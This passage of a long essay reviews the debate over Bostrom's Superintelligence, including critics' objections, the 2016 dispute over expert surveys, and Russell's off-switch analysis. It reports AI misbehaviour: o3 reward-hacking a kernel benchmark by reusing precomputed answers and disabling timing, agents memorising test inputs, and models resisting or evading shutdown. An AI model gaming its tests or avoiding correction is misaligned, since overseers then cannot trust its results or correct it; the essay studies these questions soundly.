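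Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves but denied that this improvement is typically explosive. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he argued that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. For example, even if a program could design a chip in a minute, a factory would still need time to make it.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has since supported the objection with figures. In one of Bostrom's illustrative models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the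 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad's other main example supports his argument less well. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, yet chips kept improving at about the same rate because companies put far more people and money into the work. In Bostrom's formula, the difficulty *R* and the effort *O* rose together. If machines can do the research, a company can increase *O* by running more copies of them, and the number of trained people matters less.

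Machines now supply some of that effort. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes developers handing whole programs to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the agents' contribution is hard to measure. In one test METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs calculations on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train the next model, so this is a small example of AI improving AI. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and disabled part of the timing mechanism, which made the kernel appear almost infinitely fast.

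This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The example comes from an early-2025 model and doesn't show how much genuine research later agents do, but it does show that a laboratory cannot tell from its agents' scores alone how much its research has sped up. Lawrence was surely right that growth must level off somewhere, but how far it will go first is unsettled, and it is no longer safe to assume that people will do all the work.

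### Whether intelligence brings good values

Lawrence also thought that Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence was contradictory. The machine is supposed to be better than people in all respects, yet somebody must teach it morals or it will ruin the world to make paperclips. He called it a "savant idiot", a gifted mind that does one thing very stupidly. He argued that even the simplest human balances conflicting goals, so a machine with one crude goal would be worse than people in a critical respect and therefore not superintelligent.

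That may be right about the word "intelligence". If intelligence includes judging goals well, a superintelligence can't be a paperclip maximiser. But people would then need another word for a machine that plans, invents and persuades better than anyone and whose only goal is to make paperclips, and everything that worried Bostrom would apply to that machine. Being good at reaching goals doesn't give a machine good goals, so it could pursue one that people find foolish without making a mistake by its own standards.

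Wilks asked why such a machine would keep its goal, since by definition it could override anything its programmers had done. Keeping the goal would have to be its own choice, and people change their goals all the time. Bostrom's answer is that a machine that cares only about paperclips will foresee that if it stops caring about them, fewer will be made. Wilks also suggested that a superintelligence might revere humanity, much as people have worshipped their supposed creators. That is possible, but it is a hope about the machine's values, and the machine's intelligence gives no reason to expect it.

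Davis had a stronger case for linking intelligence and morality. He argued that a machine that manipulates people needs to understand what they consider moral, because it will persuade few of them if it seems completely amoral. Davis saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands human morality to follow it. He suggested choosing a set of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not tamper with their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bensinger replied that a machine could understand morality without becoming moral, just as someone can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

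Davis was right that understanding was one of the easier problems in AI. Language models can now describe which behaviour is undesirable and explain why, but getting them to act on this has proved harder. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR acknowledged that o3 might have detected that the story about the scientists was made up, and on some other tasks o3 maintained that its cheating was what users wanted. Still, in the clearest cases it could identify what people wanted and did something else, as Bensinger had said could happen.

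Davis's second safeguard was an off switch that the machine could not reach, connected if necessary to a small grenade. This might well stop a robot, but it would not stop a program that had copied itself to another computer.

Goertzel accepted that intelligence and goals might be independent in principle, but asked why that mattered. The laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, he wrote, and nobody worries much about it. He wanted to know which goals real machines were likely to have. He argued that people would build and teach these machines, so they would not be random picks from all possible minds. He had the same doubt about instrumental convergence. Bostrom had written that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek things like resources, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent.

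Of the reviewers' objections, Goertzel's most weakens the case for expecting catastrophe, because the orthogonality thesis makes no claim about probability. He accused Bostrom of blurring the difference between plausible and likely outcomes by calling a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when Bostrom had argued only that doom was plausible. As a remedy, he proposed experimenting on AI systems less capable than people to find out when they turn against their makers.

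### The agent that keeps making paperclips

Lawrence objected in particular to a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Bostrom argued that after making and counting them, the AI would make more instead of stopping as it should. A sensible Bayesian agent, meaning one that reasons by updating probabilities, would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, so it would keep making paperclips to reduce the remaining doubt.

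Whether this follows depends on what the extra work costs. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and let *p* be the probability that it has failed without noticing. One more round of work lowers this probability to *q* and costs *c*, measured in the same units. The expected net value of the round is

(*p* − *q*) − *c*

and the agent continues while this is greater than zero. Suppose that *p* is one in a million after the first count, and that each round halves it. The first extra round gains half a millionth, the next a quarter of a millionth, and so on. The gains shrink for ever without reaching zero, so an agent with no costs never has a reason to stop. Even a minute cost changes that.

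| Cost of each round, if success is worth 1 | Extra rounds before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit |
| One trillionth | 19 |
| One billionth | 9 |
| One millionth | None |

Lawrence's definition of intelligence includes such a cost, because intelligent decisions, as he defines them, save energy. He also said that, according to the mathematics of control under uncertainty, a system should often wait and gather information, and he compared this to the suspension of judgement that the ancient sceptic Aenesidemus recommended. But Bostrom's agent values only its million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has no other use for the world's steel and electricity, so it loses nothing by using them up. People do lose something, but *c* includes their loss only if somebody has added it.

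The agent would also stop if more work might undo its success, for instance by provoking people into melting down the paperclips. A one-in-a-million chance of that outweighs a gain of half a millionth. But a powerful agent could instead deal with this risk by disarming the people.

Designers could add a penalty deliberately. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide for an online reading group on the book, mentions related remedies such as short time horizons and risk aversion. It is hard to make the penalty cover everything people care about. A penalty on energy use, for example, would not discourage a round of work that used little energy but did great harm.

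Lawrence also accused Bostrom of misusing Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Under the rule, statisticians should never assign a prior probability (one held before seeing the evidence) of 0 or 1 to a statement unless logic alone proves it true or false. Lawrence objected that Lindley meant the rule for prior probabilities, whereas Bostrom applied it to an agent that had already counted its paperclips.

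Bostrom applies Cromwell's rule correctly, because a doubt that starts above zero stays above zero. Suppose the odds of failure start at 1 to 100, and a clean inspection is a hundred times likelier if the paperclips are there. Three clean inspections bring the odds to 1 in 100 million, and a thousand more would still not bring them to zero. But Lawrence was right that Bostrom's passage needed more than Cromwell's rule to reach its conclusion, because a tiny doubt is a reason to act only if the gain from acting exceeds the loss.

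### Objective functions and reward hacking

Lawrence suspected that the idea of a single final goal came from a lack of experience with working systems. Most ML systems have an objective function, a formula for the score that training is meant to improve, but a program trained to label photographs more accurately does not want accuracy or anything else. Lawrence allowed that the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, was perhaps closer to a goal, though it too tends to be specific to one task. Goertzel agreed that Bostrom had mistaken a danger of systems built to maximise rewards for a danger of AI in general.

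The researchers were right that training a system on an objective does not simply make that objective its final goal. METR points out that o3 cheats in METR's tests even though it receives no reward for its scores there. METR attributes this to a habit that o3 learned in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried over to similar tasks. Training on the objective had a lasting effect on o3, but the resulting behaviour was less consistent than the fixed goal in Bostrom's examples would produce. Across one large set of METR's tasks o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs, and on one particular task it cheated every time.

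Reinforcement learning appears to encourage models to exploit flaws in their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which had extra reinforcement learning. That model exploited flaws 13.9 per cent of the time, against 0.6 per cent for the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports these figures, treats them as suggestive because they come from a single family of models. It also cautions against concluding from such comparisons that larger models cheat more.

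*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) bears more directly on whether systems pursue goals at all. It divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and high variance if its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Bostrom's paperclip machine would show almost pure bias because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, while failures from variance look more like industrial accidents. As models become more capable, the share of their errors due to variance changes differently for easy and hard tasks, so greater capability alone does not turn a model into a single-minded maximiser.

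Better models do not always cheat more. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but no model closed it, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. One agent produced a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. That is plainly cheating, but a weak agent can also produce a gap without cheating, by failing to make the features work together, so the smaller gap in stronger models may reflect skill as much as motives. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning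 models.

This evidence supports Goertzel more than Lawrence. More capable systems have not always behaved better, and their behaviour varies with how developers train them. None of these tests found a machine seizing power, and METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign, partly because o3's output described it openly. METR was more worried about careless remedies, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages cheating that the monitor cannot detect.

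### Steering research, and the missing data

Bostrom had discussed which areas of research society should advance and which it should hold back. Lawrence replied that AI research is mostly exploration, and nobody can turn its directions on and off like that. He gave examples of explorations and predictions that turned out differently than expected. Columbus set out for the spices of Asia and never realised what he had found. In the 1970s researchers at Xerox planned for a paperless office, but offices went on to use far more paper. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly imagined a journey to the moon, but he expected a very big gun to launch it, so preparing for his version would have meant regulating guns.

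This is a good argument against writing detailed rules early, but a weaker one against preparing at all, since Verne's travellers would have needed air however they left the ground. Because progress is unpredictable, results can also come sooner than anyone expects, as Poggio had found with photograph captions.

Lawrence's last objection was that the book ignores data. He wrote that neural networks had succeeded because they finally had enough data, much of it personal, and not because someone had invented something clever. He concluded that governments could influence AI by reforming the rules on data. Bostrom instead devoted large sections of the book to copying human brains in software. Wilks likewise found that Bostrom's arguments assumed a kind of AI built around inference and goals, which had become much less central to the field.

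Bostrom did give data some attention. Wilks quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines extending IBM's question-answering system Watson to cover the Library of Congress, which would make it "(at least) weakly superintelligent". Wilks thought this a poor example because Watson did not understand the texts it searched. Language models have since learned from enormous quantities of text, so the passage looks better than it did in 2019, and Lawrence's emphasis on data looks better still. But Lawrence's proposal to control AI through data rules would be less effective for reinforcement learning, in which a program can generate its own experience and be scored automatically.

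### A philosopher's book

The reviewers differed over whether Bostrom's background mattered. Davis did not criticize him for it and called the opening chapters the best survey of their subject he had seen. Lawrence welcomed philosophers to the debate, though he attributed some of Bostrom's mistakes to inexperience. Wilks said the first thing to ask about a frightening article on AI is whether its author knows the technology, and possibly whether they have worked with it. He did not object to philosophers as such, and said Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett had done AI a great deal of good by questioning its methods. But he complained that Bostrom showed little interest in those methods in the book.

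Goertzel thought Bostrom's training as a philosopher had helped him get a hearing that the originator of the argument had not. He traced nearly all the book's main ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who had never been to college and wrote mostly online. In his view, readers took seriously a subject that would normally "reek of SF" because Bostrom had restated these ideas in careful academic prose.

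Bostrom's institute, FHI, responded to Lawrence's technical criticism by inviting him to give a seminar and discuss it, and he accepted.

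## The 2016 dispute over what AI experts believe

Lawrence and the other reviewers gave only their own views. Writers who wanted to show what the whole field believed had at first listed eminent people. After Ramez Naam collected replies from sceptics in 2015, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a counter-list, limited to full professors with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. Such lists show that serious people hold a view, but they don't show how common the view is.

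Bostrom had already tried to measure what AI experts believe, in a survey with Vincent Müller, a colleague at FHI. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, conducted his own poll and announced that the experts disagreed with Bostrom.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom avoided phrases such as "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence" because these might have linked the survey to one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine. They also estimated how likely it was that machines far better than any human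 would follow within 2 or 30 years, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The survey went to four groups. The table gives medians for the years and for the chances of superintelligence, and averages for the chances of a bad outcome.

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Chance of an extremely bad outcome alone |
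|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

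Across all respondents, the median years were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. These medians exclude people who answered "never", as 28 of the 170 did for the 90 per cent chance.

The bottom row is a poor guide to the field. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 respondents were leading experts. The largest group had come to a conference on building general intelligence, and Walsh thought such people might be predisposed to expect it early.

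The general-intelligence group expected human-level AI only ten years earlier than the most cited authors did, but the two groups differed much more about the danger. The general-intelligence group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average, three times the other group's figure. Participants in the philosophy conference also gave a high figure, although Müller and Bostrom describe them as often critical of claims that AI would progress easily.

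People who thought the subject silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer it and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the earlier respondents from that list, which is mildly reassuring, but two people are too few to represent the 71 who had not replied.

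The results page on the PT-AI conference website gives figures for the five outcomes that differ from the published paper's and add up to 110 per cent. Under the form's instructions, each respondent's answers should add up to 100, so the averages should too. The paper's figures do, apart from rounding, and are the ones to use.

These numbers soon entered the public debate. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began its argument with answers from the most-cited group and said that AI scientists "strongly expect" high-level machine intelligence this century. This is a fair description of that group's answers, which came from 29 people.

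Müller and Bostrom also found a much older poll, published in 1973, in which Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. So a good many computer scientists took the risk seriously long before any Oxford philosopher raised it with them.

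### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni wanted to know whether leading researchers outside the general-intelligence community would be more cautious. In March 2016 AAAI, the professional body behind the Asilomar panel, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey had a single question, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

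Eighty Fellows replied. Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them.

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni's survey had a better sample of eminent researchers than Müller and Bostrom's. He received nearly three times as many replies as they had from the most cited authors, and his response rate was 41 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for that group.

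Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the Fellows believed superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By 2019 the article's headline said only that most experts considered AI less of a threat than readers might think.

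Etzioni had practical reasons for expecting a long wait. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam (ages 13 to 14). He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that thousands of teams entered and none scored above 60 per cent. In the same interview, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years. That is much closer to Bostrom's position than the headline was, though an editor may have written the headline.

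### One set of answers, two readings

Stuart Russell, who had co-written Hawking's 2014 warning, was one of the 80 and had chosen "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Fellows who expected it in forty years would have chosen the same answer whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it.

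Bostrom might well have chosen that answer too, because he thought the experts were too confident that the machines would come early. He had written that the median dates in his own surveys "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could equally have written that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They got that figure by adding the 6 Fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years to the 54 who expected it later. Etzioni had added the same 54 to the 20 who said "never". The 54 make up most of both totals, and the headlines differ because each side counted them with a different smaller group.

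Neither headline is a fair summary. "Inevitable" is too strong, because the survey had no option for "probably", and a Fellow who was 60 per cent confident would presumably have picked a date. Etzioni's headline is worse, because his data did not show whether the Fellows saw a threat. The answer "more than 25 years" also covers too wide a range. One Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer, though the two might reasonably disagree about whether to start work now.

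Etzioni's argument also depended on the premise that a danger more than 25 years away is not a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic nobody should worry about climate change. The comparison works against Etzioni's premise, but it doesn't answer Andrew Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to do yet, because people in 2016 knew how to cut emissions but did not know how to control a superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But experts have also predicted advances too early. In Michie's poll, 17 per cent expected computers to match adult human intelligence in twenty years, which would have been the early 1990s. Müller and Bostrom themselves warned that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years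 or so", no matter when one asks.

### Checking the reply against the tables

Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the respondents to Bostrom's earlier survey thought even a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines was more than 25 years away. The survey's tables support this. The median date was 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most cited authors, both more than 25 years after the survey.

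Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This can't be checked against the published table, which gives only averages. The average for the 29 respondents in this group was 21 per cent. But if 15 of them had answered 5 per cent and the other 14 had answered 38, the average would also have been 21, even though most answers were below 15. The claim may well be right, since Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, where anyone could count them, and Dafoe and Russell prepared a longer comparison of the two surveys. Even so, "more than half" of this group could mean as few as 15 people.

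Dafoe and Russell considered the two surveys entirely consistent, and the results did roughly agree on timing. The most cited authors had given a median of 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, and an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. People with those views would mostly answer "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question. Walsh also found the results similar if Etzioni's question is taken to mean a 90 per cent chance, but thought the question too ambiguous, and its answer options too coarse, to support many conclusions.

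Walsh then ran a better test of Etzioni's suspicion. In early 2017 he put Müller and Bostrom's question about dates to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. The readers' median was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040. So Etzioni was probably right that this figure made the field seem to expect the technology sooner than it did. Walsh did not ask about danger either.

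Etzioni could have found better evidence for his headline in Müller and Bostrom's own table, where the most cited authors gave good outcomes an average probability of 60 per cent and bad outcomes 21 per cent. He would also have had to report the 8 per cent they gave to existential catastrophe, which is high for a group he considered unworried. Larger surveys soon followed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Dafoe helped to run, found that the median machine learning researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a one-in-twenty chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later surveyed 2,778 researchers.

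### The remark about Donald Trump

Etzioni's article also quoted comments from the Fellows. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints some of them. One anonymous Fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger", said his institute existed to find threats to humanity, and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of making an *ad hominem* attack under the pretext of disputing a survey.

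The insult reflects a reasonable worry that someone whose job is to look for catastrophes may find too many, and may choose whom to survey accordingly. That is a reason to check Bostrom's sample, which did turn out to be lopsided. But the check works just as well without knowing who ran the survey, and it doesn't show whether a superintelligent machine would be hard to control. The Fellow didn't complain that Bostrom was a philosopher, and could have said the same about a physicist in charge of the same institute.

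Bostrom's standing as an outsider mattered more in the article's subtitle, which promised the views of "the people who should really know". Dafoe and Russell did not dispute that AI researchers were the right people to ask. They answered that Bostrom had asked them too, and that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all worried about AI earlier. The magazine identified Dafoe only by his post at Yale, but Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced the reply as the work of one of its research associates. This affiliation doesn't affect Dafoe and Russell's arithmetic, but it might have mattered to readers deciding which experts to trust.

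Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He wrote that he should not have quoted the remark about Trump, and that Bostrom had accepted his apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that his article had offered "unique data" on the risk of AI, but he did not address the objection that he had never asked about risk. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

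Etzioni later proposed a list of warning signs that human-level AI is near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises the list, which includes fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test.

The 25-year period in his poll ends in March 2041. In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were still much more cautious than the warnings of AI laboratory leaders, who said that superintelligence was close.

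## Stuart Russell makes the case from inside the field

Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider than anyone else who defended Bostrom in print. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 1,300 universities use the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. If AI researchers had rejected Bostrom's argument mainly because a philosopher made it, we would expect them to have received Russell noticeably better.

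In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell describes how he came to worry about AI. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, some people had begun to think that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 Russell had decided that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out the idea on an audience of mostly retired people at a London art gallery, asking them to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years.

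Russell was speaking about the danger in public before *Superintelligence* appeared. Bostrom thanks him in the book for discussions, and it is unclear which of them influenced the other more. Russell also drafted the open letter of January 2015 and signed it first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), so the text that so many ML researchers signed came from someone in their own field.

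### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell first defended Bostrom in a short essay for the website Edge in November 2014. He was replying to Jaron Lanier, who had compared belief in the danger from AI to a religion. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that a swarm of cheap assassination drones would be equally deadly whether a program or a gang of teenagers controlled it, and that society should worry about the drones rather than the software.

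In his reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell granted that people had made many poor arguments for alarm, such as simply extrapolating the growth in computing power or imagining a machine that becomes conscious and turns evil. He complained that critics kept answering these arguments and ignoring the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. He worried about a machine's ability to make good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. The internet would connect such a machine to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure, so it would not need drones of its own.

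He also restated the paperclip problem in terms engineers would recognise. If a system controls many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a slight gain on the objective outweighs any change in the others. Russell later gave the example of a climate-control system tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. It might do so by reducing the human population to zero, since its objective leaves out people.

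The title refers to the story of Rutherford and Szilard. Russell told it here in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested thinking about advanced AI in terms of centuries. Dafoe and Russell later used the same story against Etzioni.

The story is a good reply to anyone who calls a technology impossible. But Russell overstates how fast things moved when he writes that the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved" in less than a day. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in September 1933 but did not demonstrate a fission reaction in uranium until March 1939, as Russell's own essay records. Five and a half years is a short time to prepare for a dangerous technology, but it gives some warning.

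Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from intelligence alone to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this with nuclear fusion research, in which containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the work. He did not ask governments to regulate basic research.

### What Russell kept and what he changed

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell credits Bostrom with a detailed case for taking the risk seriously. Russell accepts the orthogonality thesis, which he traces to the philosopher David Hume, and says engineers already take it for granted. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. He also accepts instrumental convergence, including the claim that a machine would resist being switched off.

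Russell's main change was to place the fault in the field's normal way of working. AI researchers have long called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Engineers choose the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the "standard model" and notes that economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the better a machine becomes at pursuing a fixed objective, the more harm it can do to whatever they left out. Bostrom had presented this as a danger of future superintelligence, but Russell considered it an existing flaw and called it "simply bad engineering".

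This let Russell use existing examples. Social media companies had built algorithms to choose the posts users were most likely to click. According to Russell, the algorithms learned to change the users, since a person with more predictable tastes is easier to please. He blamed the algorithms for "the resurgence of fascism", among other things. The mechanism is plausible, but describing an algorithm is not nearly enough to explain a political movement.

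Russell also relied much less on an intelligence explosion. In his 2022 essay he wrote that there would be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, because abilities vary too much. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. This avoids Ernest Davis's objection that Bostrom had treated intelligence as a single quantity. Some writers had gone further than Davis and concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

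Russell also replied to Andrew Ng, arguing that if astronomers discovered an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He thought a better version of Ng's comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. These analogies address the claim that the danger is too remote, but Ng had also doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet, and Russell needed a research programme to answer that doubt.

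### The off switch in numbers

It struck Russell on the Paris Metro in 2014 that designers should stop giving a machine an objective and leaving it to pursue that objective on its own, according to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article about his work. He thought the machine should instead try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is, and learn more by watching what they do.

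Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what such a machine would do about its off switch. Russell was one of the co-authors. In their model, a robot has thought of an action and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who judges correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so the average values of the options, given what the robot believes, are

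act at once: E[*U*]

switch itself off: 0

wait for the person: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot accepts the off switch because a person who presses it has told the robot that the action was a mistake.

Russell illustrates this with an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Given what the assistant knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so an assistant whose only goal is to benefit Alice will ask.

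The result depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how good Alice's judgement is. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, rejecting hotels she would like and accepting ones she would not. The value of asking falls to 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, which is below 10 once *e* exceeds about 31 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for assistants that know more about her.

| What the assistant thinks the booking is worth | Booking at once | Asking, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which the assistant stops asking |
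|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As the assistant learns what Alice likes, it has less reason to let her overrule it. Once it is certain, it will ignore her if she ever makes mistakes. This is dangerous if the assistant is confident and wrong, but fine if it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. The model also assumes that the assistant can learn about *U* only from Alice's decision. If it has other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

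Russell later helped to find another limit. In the original model, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, gave the machine information that the person lacks. They found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person would sometimes avoid being switched off, and that letting the two communicate a little could make the machine defer less. This behaviour serves the person in the model because both want the same outcome, but someone watching a real machine evade its off switch could not easily tell whether it was being helpful.

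The model differs most from practice in assuming that the robot already wants whatever is best for the person. The mathematics explains why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train one. Russell expected such robots to become easier to build. In 2022 he predicted that the field would probably move away from relying on deep learning alone and towards systems built on logic and probability, in which engineers could represent uncertainty about preferences explicitly. So far that has not happened. The most capable systems are still large neural networks, and engineers have not explicitly specified their goals, if they have any.

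### The argument about the coffee

Russell's slogan for instrumental convergence was that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He told Vanity Fair that Yann LeCun's view that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", and LeCun took this as being called stupid.

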